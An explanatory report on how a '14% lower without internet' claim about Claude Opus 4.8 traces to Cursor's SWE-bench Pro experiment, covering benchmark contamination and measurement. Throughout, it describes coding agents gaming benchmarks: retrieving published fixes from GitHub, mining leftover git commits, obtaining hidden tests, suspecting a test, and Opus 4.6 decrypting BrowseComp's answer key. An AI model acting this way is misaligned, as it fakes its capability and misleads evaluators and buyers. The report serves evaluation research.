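# Better Stack's report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 14% lower without internet access

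## The report, its source and the kind of test it concerns

Claude Opus 4.8 is a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 the technology site Geeky Gadgets ran an article headlined "AI Benchmarks: Opus 4.8 Performance Falls 14% Without Internet Access". It summarised an explainer by Better Stack, a company that sells monitoring software. The 14% figure almost certainly comes from an experiment published two weeks earlier by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. In that experiment, the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when its internet access was restricted. No separate test by Better Stack has been found.

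A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. SWE-bench Pro uses programming tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the projects' developers have already completed each task. Cursor found that Opus 4.8 often looked up the developers' solutions and reproduced them.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI companies use scores of this kind to promote new models and that other companies use them to decide which tools to buy. Anthropic's launch page for Opus 4.8 has a table comparing it with its predecessor and other models on tests that include coding. A model can't find published answers to problems in a customer's private code, so it matters to that customer how much of a score came from finding published answers.

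### How the figure travelled

The original source is a post on Cursor's website, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. It compares a model's scores on the same tasks with access to both the web and the project's history, and with access to neither. In the title, "reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Rogero's (2026) survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, dates the post to 25 June 2026.

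Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents in it. Nine days before the post, Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX had signed a binding all-stock deal for Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. Cursor also trains its own coding model, Composer, and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose tasks, according to Epoch AI, come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Jain ends up preferring benchmarks made from non-public code and gives CursorBench as the example, so Cursor had something to gain from the argument. But the post reports an even larger fall for Composer 2.5 than for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the aim was not only to make a competitor look bad.

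Better Stack sells tools for detecting website outages and finding their causes. A page by its investor Creandum, *See inside any tech stack and resolve any incident*, gives 2021 as the founding year and lists monitoring, logging, incident management and status pages as the products. The company also has a large audience among developers. Plushcap's *Better Stack YouTube Views* lists 109,000 subscribers and 756 videos for its channel in February 2026. An explainer about other people's benchmark results fits reasonably well with publishing for that audience.

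Aggregators, sites that condense other outlets' stories, then picked up the Geeky Gadgets article. AInauten News' *AI Benchmarks* (2026), dated 9 July, lists the article's main points. The first is that Opus 4.8 "reportedly" loses 14% without web access and "historical code repositories". The second example is Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, on SST-2, a test in which a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Qwen's score allegedly drops from 90% to between 30% and 40% after correcting for contamination, meaning the model's earlier exposure to the test material. Neither Qwen nor SST-2 appears in Cursor's post. The explainer therefore seems to combine results from several sources, which makes it more likely that the Opus figure was borrowed too.

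The summary does not name Cursor, so the link is an inference, but a strong one, because the model, the number and the two things taken away all match. Another version of the summary, by AInauten News, adds that GPT models, which come from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, fell less sharply, and Jain reports that as well. The one mismatch is the unit. Subtracting 73.0% from 87.1% gives a fall of 14.1 percentage points, which is about 16% of the starting score. Someone probably wrote per cent instead of percentage points, a common slip. The alternative is that Better Stack ran its own test on the same model with the same restrictions, got a slightly different result that rounded to the same number, and left no record of the test.

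The software vendor Hyrax's blog post *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (19 July 2026) credits Cursor with finding the 14-point drop. The post is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of where the figure came from, but it shows that the source was easy to find ten days after the headline.

AInauten's editors call the exact Opus number unverified in one version of their summary, and in another they note that the article relays an argument by Better Stack without presenting a full primary study. Both cautions are fair about the article, but the number does have a primary source, Cursor's post, where readers can check it.

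The retelling also changed some of the content. The headline mentions only the internet, but Cursor cut off both the internet and the repository's history. "Historical code repositories" is a garbled description of that history. The model had the project's code in both conditions, but in the restricted one it lost the record of how that code had changed. The headline also omits which benchmark Cursor used and that the model ran at its highest effort setting.

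Cursor published about four weeks after Opus 4.8 was released. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives the release date as 28 May 2026, as does a launch-day page by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026). According to Maier, Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, fifteen days after the AInauten summary, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

### Models, agents and repositories

A language model cannot open a file or visit a website by itself, though people often say that "the model" took a coding test. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) distinguishes the language model, a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text, from the harness, the ordinary, untrained software around it. Together they form an agent.

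The agent works in a loop. The harness starts a history with the task as its first entry and sends it to the model with a list of available tools, such as ones for reading a file, editing it or running a command. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the history and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, and the harness treats that reply as the final answer. A coding task can take many rounds.

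What the agent can reach therefore depends on the harness. If the harness runs a command that downloads a web page and the network is open, the page goes into the history and the model can use it on the next round. If the network is closed, the model gets an error message instead. A test score depends on both the model and the harness, and Cursor's comparison holds the model fixed while changing the harness.

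The effort setting also affects the result. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 runs at "high" effort by default, and that users can get better results by choosing "extra" or "max", which let the model use more tokens (the small chunks of text it reads and writes). "Opus 4.8 Max" in Cursor's post refers to the same model at the top setting.

Most software projects keep track of their code with a program called git. A folder under git's control is called a repository, and developers save each step of their work in it as a commit. Gui describes a commit as containing a pointer to a snapshot of the whole project at that moment, the author, a message saying what changed, and the identifiers of the commits that came just before. Because each commit points back to its parents, the repository holds not only the current files but also a connected history that may go back many years. Git can compare any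 commit with its parent and print the difference, which programmers call a patch. Applying a patch to the older version produces the newer one.

In git, a branch is a movable name that points to a commit. A developer who resets a branch to a commit from two years ago sees the files as they were then, but the later commits stay in the repository's storage. Even when no name points to them any more, they remain until git runs a clean-up, which by default keeps anything recent. Someone who knows the right commands can still read them, which lets programmers recover work they threw away by accident. It also means that if someone uses an old version of a project as a test question, the test-taker may be able to find the answer in the later commits.

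### One task from start to finish

One task in SWE-bench Pro comes from Tutanota, an encrypted e-mail program. Tutanota uses a separate library for encryption, and when decryption fails, the library raises its own error. Other parts of the program can handle only Tutanota's version of that error. The code that handles login credentials turns Tutanota's version into a notice that a key has become permanently invalid. The task is to convert the library's error into Tutanota's.

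Tasks like this come from ordinary software maintenance. Someone reports a problem, usually as an "issue" on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. A developer writes a fix and often adds tests, which are short programs that check that the code behaves as it should. The developer then submits the fix as a pull request, a public page showing every changed line. Others review it and, if satisfied, merge it into the project.

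Benchmark builders later look for pairs of a problem and its fix. They copy the whole repository and reset it to the base commit, the state of the code just before the fix went in. Then they split the merged change in two. The part that alters the program becomes the reference fix (many papers say "reference patch" or "gold patch"), and the part that adds or alters tests becomes the hidden tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists two groups of tests to count for each task. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they show whether the problem is gone. In the Tutanota case, such a test could trigger the library's error and check which error results. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they detect whether an agent broke something else while repairing the problem.

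The agent also needs instructions, which in the original SWE-bench were the issue as the developers had written it. That can be unfair, because a bug report rarely mentions details the tests depend on, such as the name of a new function. SWE-bench Pro adds text by human writers, so that each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interface (the names and inputs that other code will use). The writers have to say what the program should do without revealing how the developers did it. Their first text for the Tutanota task broke this rule by pointing the agent to the block of code that needed changing. Dan and colleagues, who revised the benchmark in 2026, replaced that with a description of the behaviour alone.

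At the start of the test, the agent gets the instructions and a container, a sealed-off copy of a small computer system with the old code and the necessary tools installed. It typically searches the code for the relevant place, reads the files around it, makes a change, runs any existing tests, and tries again if something fails. In SWE-bench Pro, the reference fix often spans several files, so finding the places to edit is a good part of the work.

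A program called the verifier then adds the hidden tests, runs them and reads the output. A task counts as solved only if all the listed tests pass, with no partial credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. The public set has 731 tasks, so each is worth a little under 0.14 of a percentage point.

The verifier checks only what the finished code does. An agent that spends an hour working out the Tutanota error handling gets the same mark as one that downloads the developers' solution, provided both sets of changes pass. The developers' solution will pass if the task works properly, because the builders chose the tests to fit it. When Dan and colleagues checked the 642 tasks in their revised set, the developers' solution passed every task and a patch that changed nothing failed every task. An agent that handed in the developers' solution each time would therefore score 100%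 without solving any of the problems itself.

### A published answer for every task

Builders accept this arrangement because, for little effort, it gives them tasks that real developers needed to do and hidden tests that can grade any number of attempts without a human reader. Gui makes the same point about training, where AI companies use such environments at scale to reward models for code that passes, since no person has to judge the result.

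An earlier benchmark in the family, SWE-bench Verified, had already run into trouble because its tasks came from public sources. It consists of 500 Python tasks that human annotators had screened for fairness. By Ganhotra's dates, OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, is that models may have been trained on the problems and their solutions. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, since those students may not remember the material word for word but will do better than students who never saw it.

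SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, was the intended successor and is harder and broader. Its 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks come from 11 actively maintained projects, and as in the earlier benchmarks, each task starts from a change that the project's developers had already merged.

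A model that never saw a particular fix in training can still look it up during the test, if the harness allows it. Jain singles out benchmarks made from old, repaired bugs as especially exposed to this. The fix is on the pull request page and in the current version of the file on GitHub. It may also be in the container, if the builders reset the repository without removing the later commits. The project published the solution to the Tutanota task before the benchmark task existed, and it has been available since.

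## The experiment behind the 14% figure

Earlier research had shown that answers to coding benchmarks can leak through public sources, and Jain wanted to measure how much this affects current coding agents. Cursor first ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and a second AI agent checked the records to count how often the model had copied a published fix. Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the web and the repository history closed off, and compared the scores.

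### The audit

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run on one task, containing the commands the agent ran and their output. For each task, Cursor gave its auditor the problem statement and the whole trajectory, and the auditor had to determine whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. Cursor did not include whether the run had passed. This is a sensible precaution, because that information might have made the auditor quicker to flag passing runs as copied.

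The auditor found what Jain calls upstream lookup in 57% of the trajectories, or about 417. In these, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. The auditor found git-history mining in 9% of trajectories, or about 66. Here the agent searched the git history stored in the container for the later commit that fixed the bug and copied the patch. In a few odder cases, agents got hold of the tests themselves. One found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference fix, and another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error text needed to pass them into its code.

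The most quoted result is that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. It solved 637 tasks, a score of 87.1%, so it retrieved the fix in about 400 of them and solved the other 236 or so without retrieving it. But the model can solve more than 236 tasks unaided, since it solved more than twice that many when Cursor took the published answers away.

Jain does not say how many runs included both an upstream lookup and git-history mining, so it is safer not to add the 57% and 9% and quote 66% as a total. If no run included both, the total would be 66% of all runs, or about 482. Only about 400 of those can be successes, so roughly 80 of the 94 failed runs would also have retrieved the fix. That would be strange, because the reference fix passes the hidden tests. Probably some agents tried both methods, and the auditor counted them twice. If every run that mined the git history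 also included an upstream lookup, only about 16 failed runs would have retrieved the fix.

The post also does not name the model behind the auditor or give its error rate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, compared an AI judge's verdicts with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. This is somewhat reassuring, because many of Cursor's cases should be unambiguous, since the trajectory contains both the command that fetched the fix and the text of the fix.

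Other cases are less clear. Jain's example of upstream lookup is a request to GitHub for the files changed in a pull request to Apache Druid, a database. The command keeps the file names and discards the code changes that arrive in the same response. Jain says the agent then reproduced the fix. An agent that stopped at the file names and wrote the change itself would have had real help, but not the answer. Two careful human reviewers could easily disagree about how to classify that run, and the post does not explain how the auditor handled such cases.

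### The rerun

Cursor compared two harnesses to find out whether the model needed to copy fixes, since an audit can show only whether it copied them. In the standard harness, the agent could reach the web and the repository's history. In the strict harness, Cursor replaced the history with a single commit and blocked the network, except for downloads from approved package registries, which distribute software libraries.

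Cursor did this with SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. It tested its own model, Composer 2.5, alongside Opus.

| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 16.2% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 27.7% |
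| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 10.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9.5% |

Composer's drop on SWE-bench Pro was the largest in the study. It solved about 151 fewer tasks than it had with unrestricted access, a decline of more than a quarter.

An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than 1 point on each benchmark under the same restrictions, so most of the tasks must have remained solvable. This makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8 scored lower because the strict harness broke some of the tasks, for instance by stopping the agent from installing software it needed. Opus 4.8 gained something from open access that Opus 4.6 did not, and the audit suggests that this was mostly published fixes.

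The 87.1% was unusually high. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at launch, and Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists that figure next to 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI put the highest frontier-model score on the public tasks at 80.3%. Cursor's standard score is about 18 points above Anthropic's figure, and even its strict score is almost 4 points above it.

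The 14.1 points are the difference between two scores that Cursor produced, so subtracting them from the score that Anthropic advertises would be a mistake. Cursor used its own harness and the highest effort setting, and either could account for part of the difference between its scores and Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have restricted the agent's access more than Cursor did in its standard runs. Cursor's comparison therefore does not show how much retrieval raised Anthropic's score, if at all.

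### Two corrections to the headline

The 14% in Geeky Gadgets' headline should be 14 percentage points. A 14% fall would have left the model at 74.9%, almost 2 points above the score Cursor measured. The model solved 103 fewer tasks, down from 637 to 534, and its failures more than doubled, from 94 to 197. The drop in points, the fall in solved tasks and the rise in failures all correctly describe the same result but sound very different, so giving both scores is the clearest way to report it.

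The headline also omits that Cursor removed the repository history. Cursor may have caused some of that confusion itself, because the caption on the chart at the top of the post mentions only restricted internet access. In the body of the post, Jain more carefully calls the gap a "proxy for the combined effect" of removing the history and restricting internet access.

To separate the effects of the web and the git history, Cursor would have needed two more sets of runs, one with only the web blocked and one with only the history blocked. In the audit, upstream lookup was about six times as common as git-history mining, so the web probably accounts for most of the 14.1 points. But the points can't simply be divided six to one, because an agent that can't reach GitHub may look in the history instead, or the reverse. If agents switch easily, blocking only one channel could leave the score almost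 unchanged, and most of the drop would appear only when both were blocked.

The headline's phrase "Without Internet Access" is also slightly too strong, given that the agents could still download packages.

### Conditions that affect the size of the fall

Jain gives two caveats in footnotes, and both could change the numbers quite a lot.

Each test starts from a container image, a stored copy of the task's files and software. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the original benchmark, have since removed the later commits from their images, with further clean-up in early 2026. Cursor had copied its images before that repair. A team that starts from repaired images should see less git-history mining, and perhaps a smaller gap between the two harnesses. The repair does not affect the 57% of runs in which the agent found the fix on the web. It is also unclear from the post how far the repair applies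 to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built separately.

The other is the prompt. According to Jain, the size of the gap and the number of attempts to find the answer depend on how Cursor instructs the model. Attempts became more frequent when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. That makes sense, since an agent that may not give up has to try something else when its own ideas fail, and one option is to look for the fix. But the post does not give the wording of the prompts or the size of this effect. The 14.1-point gap is for whatever prompt Cursor used in the published runs, and another team could get a noticeably different number with the same model.

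The effort setting also matters, because the headline result comes from "max" and many users will never change the default, "high". On SWE-bench Multilingual, where Jain reports both, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at "high" and 9.1 at "max". There is no "high" figure for SWE-bench Pro, so the drop there at the default setting is unknown.

The tasks also have problems. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026 after judging almost 30% of its tests to be broken. The Decoder describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent would fail by following the instructions and pass by copying the developers' code. Some of the 103 lost tasks may be like this, in which case better programming would not have helped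 the model pass them.

### How much could be chance

The post has no error bars and does not mention repeat runs, which matter because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Cursor warns readers of its CursorBench leaderboard that results vary and that small differences in score may mean nothing, but the post has no such warning.

A rough calculation helps here. If each task counts as an independent pass or fail, and each score comes from a single run of *n* = 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

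√(0.871 × 0.129 / 731 + 0.730 × 0.270 / 731) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, roughly 4 points in either direction, which puts the fall somewhere between 10 and 18 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result on SWE-bench Pro, although the decimal in "14.1" suggests more precision than a single run could provide.

SWE-bench Multilingual has only 300 tasks, so its scores are noisier. The same method gives a margin of about 5 points for Opus and 7 for Composer, so Composer's 7.5-point drop is only just distinguishable from no drop.

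The Multilingual scores, however, don't seem to come from single full runs. Each of the 300 tasks is worth a third of a point, so one run could produce 91.00% or 91.33% but not the 91.16% that Jain reports. Cursor may have averaged several runs, which would make the real margins narrower, or it may have left out tasks on which the software failed. The post doesn't explain the figure.

Cursor also does not report auditing the runs in the strict harness, so the post has no direct count of how often agents still found a published fix after the restrictions. If some did, 73.0% still slightly overstates what the model achieves on its own.

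### Cursor's interest in the result

Besides selling Composer, Cursor had another reason to welcome doubts about Opus 4.8's coding scores, because it was about to help launch a competitor. When SpaceX's purchase of Cursor became definite in June, Fortune (2026) described the aim as a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX's AI division was already training Grok 4.5 with Cursor, and the model came out on 8 July, thirteen days after the post. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a chart in the announcement showed it beating Opus 4.8 on several important benchmarks.

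The even larger drop in Composer's score counts against the idea that this decided the outcome. Jain also says that Cursor does not consider Composer's standard SWE-bench Pro score reliable.

Cursor's experiment is a reason to distrust the scores it advertises. Its product page, *Composer*, still lists 79.8% for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, even though the page now has a banner announcing that Cursor has been renamed Grok Build. That score is close to the 79.15% from the standard harness and about 8 points above the 71.6% from the strict one. The page also puts Composer ahead of GPT-5.5, which it lists at 77.8%, but in the strict harness GPT-5.5 scored higher than Composer, with 74.4% at its "xhigh" setting.

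The preference for CursorBench also deserves some suspicion. Its tasks are private, so an agent can't look up the answers, but outsiders can't check the tasks either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 finished third in several outside coding tests, after Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but came first on CursorBench when all the models ran at their default settings. On Cursor's product page, Composer scores 63.2% against 61.6% for Opus 4.7 and 59.2% for GPT-5.5 at their defaults, but the other two pass it at higher effort, with 64.8% and 64.3%.

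The results for the current version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.1, look less favourable to Cursor and give little sign that it designed the test to flatter its own products. On Cursor's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Neon is first with 65.4%. The best result for a Grok model is 48.6%, in 22nd place on a list that includes most models at several effort settings.

A similar test run by somebody else is a better protection against a biased source. Zheng and colleagues have since run controlled experiments on how agents get round the intended limits of SWE-bench Pro. According to Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, they found four ways, which make the differences between the leading models' scores partly artificial. This supports Cursor's general finding, but not the specific figure of 14.1 points.

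## How agents find a published fix, and how that differs from remembering it

The agents in Cursor's experiment found published fixes while the test was running, which is called runtime retrieval. Memorisation happens before the test, during training. If a fix was in the model's training data, the model may be able to reproduce it without looking it up.

A model can earn full marks by retrieving a published fix or by remembering it. Retrieval shows up in the trajectory, which contains the command and its output. Memorisation may not show up at all, because a model can leave the same record whether it remembers six correct lines or works them out. Testers can block a website to prevent retrieval from it, but they can't easily remove a memorised fix from a model.

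### Where agents find the fix

The simplest place to look for a published fix is the project's code host, usually GitHub, which has the pull request and the repaired file. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to stop agents from fetching fixes during its SWE-bench Pro runs, it blocked five GitHub addresses, because the site serves web pages, raw files and downloads from different addresses.

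The web also has copies of the benchmarks, because builders publish their tasks so that others can run them. One agent in Cursor's audit found such a copy, and an agent can land on one by accident if it searches for a phrase from its instructions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that answer questions by searching the web, divides such leaks into three levels. In the mildest, the search results reveal only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. In the next, the agent finds material behind the question, such as the article its writer used, which narrows the search considerably. In the worst, the agent finds the answer itself. For a coding task, the equivalents would be a search result that mentions SWE-bench, the developers' discussion of the bug, and the merged fix, and a single run can include all three.

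An agent doesn't need the web to find a published fix if the builders left the project's history in the container. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous code out of web pages, with the full history available. The bug description hinted that the fault was a regression, meaning that something that used to work had broken. Before editing any code, the agent looked for the original fix. It searched the history once, for an issue number, then opened the commit it found and made almost the same changes line by line. Because the bug was a regression, that commit may have been an earlier repair that any developer could have read at the time. Either way, the search saved the agent most of the work of devising a fix. The paper treats web search and project history as two routes to the same fix, so blocking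 only one of them isn't enough.

Some agents also search the rest of the container. Gui tested models with the network blocked and the later commits removed, and many of the models searched temporary folders, installed packages and software caches for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. This can work because a container often has a second copy of the program the agent is repairing, installed as ordinary software.

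### Why rewinding a repository leaves the later commits in place

Resetting a repository to the base commit leaves the later commits in git's storage, and according to CAIS, the original SWE-bench Pro setup did not remove them.

Git stores the contents of each file, the list of files in each folder, and each commit as separate objects. It labels every object with a hash, a long string of characters computed from the object's content. Changing the content would change the hash, so git adds new objects instead of editing existing ones. Git keeps branch names and version tags, which Gui calls references, separately from these objects, so a reset moves a name without deleting any object.

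The rewound repository can seem at first to contain no later commits, because a commit records its parents but not its children. An agent that lists the history of the current branch sees only the current commit and earlier ones. But the later commits may still be reachable through a second branch, a tag for a newer release, or git's record of where each branch stood on the server the project was copied from. If the agent lists the history of all branches, the later commits appear with their messages.

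Deleting those names doesn't solve the problem either. Git logs where each name used to point, and its clean-up doesn't delete commits in that log. Git also has commands that list every object in the store, or only those that no name leads to any more, and an agent can use them to read the fix.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found an incomplete repair in SWE-bench Multilingual. The code that built the containers removed later commits from Python projects, but for projects in other languages it removed only the link to the server that the project came from. Removing the link stops git from downloading new commits through it but leaves the ones already downloaded. Some task descriptions contained pull request numbers, so agents could search the history for the number and find the fix.

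### Clues that an answer exists

An agent has more reason to search if something suggests that a fix exists. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a small program for filtering structured data. Programmers often start by reproducing a bug, and the agent tried to do this with the copy of jq already installed in the container. But the container was built after the developers fixed the bug, so that copy was newer than the source code in the repository, and the bug did not appear.

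According to Jain, the agent inferred that the developers had already solved the problem, which pushed it to look for their solution. Jain presents this as an example of how models come to suspect that they are in a test. But the agent didn't strictly need that suspicion, because a working version next to a broken one is enough to show that a fix exists. Someone building a test container could leave the same clue by accident in almost any container that includes a recent release of the program.

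Gui describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash clearly suspected a test. While working on a fault in the Linux kernel, the model noticed that the repository's recorded origin was a temporary folder. It reasoned in writing that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the base commit, and that the later history might still be there with only the names rewound. It searched for orphaned commits, tried to reach the kernel's website and looked for another copy of the source code on the disk. Gui had closed all these routes, so the model went ahead with its own plan.

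In March 2026, Anthropic reported a more elaborate case involving BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks for facts that are hard to find online. Agents need the web to answer, so testers can't simply cut off the network. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry dated 9 March in a public database of AI incidents, covers the case. Claude Opus 4.6 began with a normal search, then treated the question's unusual structure as suspicious and worked out which benchmark it came from.

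The benchmark's builders encrypted the answers with XOR, a simple method that uses the same password to scramble and unscramble text. The Decoder reports that both the method and the password were in the benchmark's public code. The model found them and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't handle the encrypted file's format, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

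The effect on the overall score was small. Anthropic later searched its runs again with a better detector and found three more unintended solutions in its best single-agent result. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The detector also found eleven in a multi-agent result. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those eleven questions, and the agents still got eight right, so that score fell by three questions out of 1,266, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that finds a leaked answer may therefore have been able to answer without it, as was also true of many tasks in Cursor's experiment.

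### Reports of copying before Cursor's experiment

The leftover commits were publicly known well before June 2026. Gui cites issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page, where Jacob Kahn described "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation" in 2025, and a blog post from the same year titled "Claude 4 hacked SWE-bench by peeking at future commits". Agents had used ordinary git commands to read later commits, tags and the log of old branch positions, where they found the reference fix.

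SWE-bench's maintainers made their first repair in pull request 471, probably soon after Kahn's report, since GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence. The repair did not fix SWE-bench Pro, where CAIS saw agents find fixes through both the git history and the network. CAIS published a collection of trajectories as evidence. Connor Adams also reported the git history problem in issue 93 on SWE-bench Pro's GitHub page.

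In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published figures for individual models while launching DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in showing the faults of SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the roughly 90 runs per configuration. The judge marked more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 as cheated because the agent had read the merged fix in the history and pasted it into its own solution. These runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. The rate for Google's Gemini models was around 1%, and the judge found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

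These percentages come from small samples. Twelve per cent of 90 runs is about eleven runs, so the gap between 18% and 25% could easily be chance, especially since the three runs on a task are likely to have similar results. The contrast between Claude and GPT is more convincing, but finding no cases in a sample this small doesn't show that GPT models never do it.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), from the following month, suggests that GPT models do sometimes open the published fix. It compares SWE-bench Pro scores before and after later commits were removed from the containers. In the original containers, GPT-5.4 opened the commit with the reference fix on 5.33% of tasks, slightly more often than Opus 4.6, at 4.67%. This finding and Datacurve's can probably both be right. If GPT-5.4 opens the fix on about one task in nineteen, a random sample of 30 tasks would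 include none of those tasks about one time in five. Datacurve's judge was also looking for passes that came from copying, so it might not have counted a run in which the agent opened the fix and then wrote its own solution.

Both *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* and *Claw-SWE-Bench* measured what happened to scores once the later commits were gone:

| Model | Benchmark | Fall in points | Source |
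|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 6.87 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 3.66 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 3.32 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
| Kimi 2.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 5.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
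| Qwen 3.6-flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |

*Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models, and none scored higher after the clean-up. That is good evidence that the leak raised scores, because if the changes were only noise, some scores should have gone up.

The sizes of the score drops fit less well with Cursor's results. Cursor blocked access to both the history and the web, which should lower a model's score at least as much as blocking the history alone. Yet in Cursor's runs, Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on the effort setting. The harnesses were different, and the prompts may have been too.

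How much a leak helps can depend heavily on the prompt. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that when two smaller models were told to inspect the git history, the leak raised Qwen3.6 27B's score by about 17% and Qwen3-Coder Next's by about 21%, compared with cleaned containers. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from whether they happen to look at the history. The size of the effect may not carry over from one team's setup to another's, even for the same model.

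### Evidence that models remember fixes

OpenAI had retired SWE-bench Verified by then, partly because of memorisation. It explained the decision on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which compares memorisation to students seeing an exam early.

The other reason was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138 tasks. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other function name fails.

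Unfair tests of this kind give an advantage to a model that has memorized the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly required in the problem statement. The model's written reasoning included the idea that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model was using information about later releases to predict what the tests would check.

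OpenAI then tested models from three companies for memorisation. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task, and had it question another model for up to 15 turns about what that model remembered. A judge model rated the answers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function from a short piece of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash detailed the problem and the fix, including the line numbers, from only a task's identifier.

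The questioner in this method knew the answers and could have given them away. OpenAI had a second judge model check the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They don't show how many points memorisation added to any model's score, and a model that recites a fix after persistent questioning may not recall it during an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of recall during a run, since GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while working on the task.

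The same check on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix word for word. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. But the check covered only what models remembered, and agents could still access later commits in the public SWE-bench Pro containers. A benchmark can show little memorisation and still let agents retrieve fixes. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, citing broken tasks rather than either kind of leak.

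### The claim about Qwen 2.5

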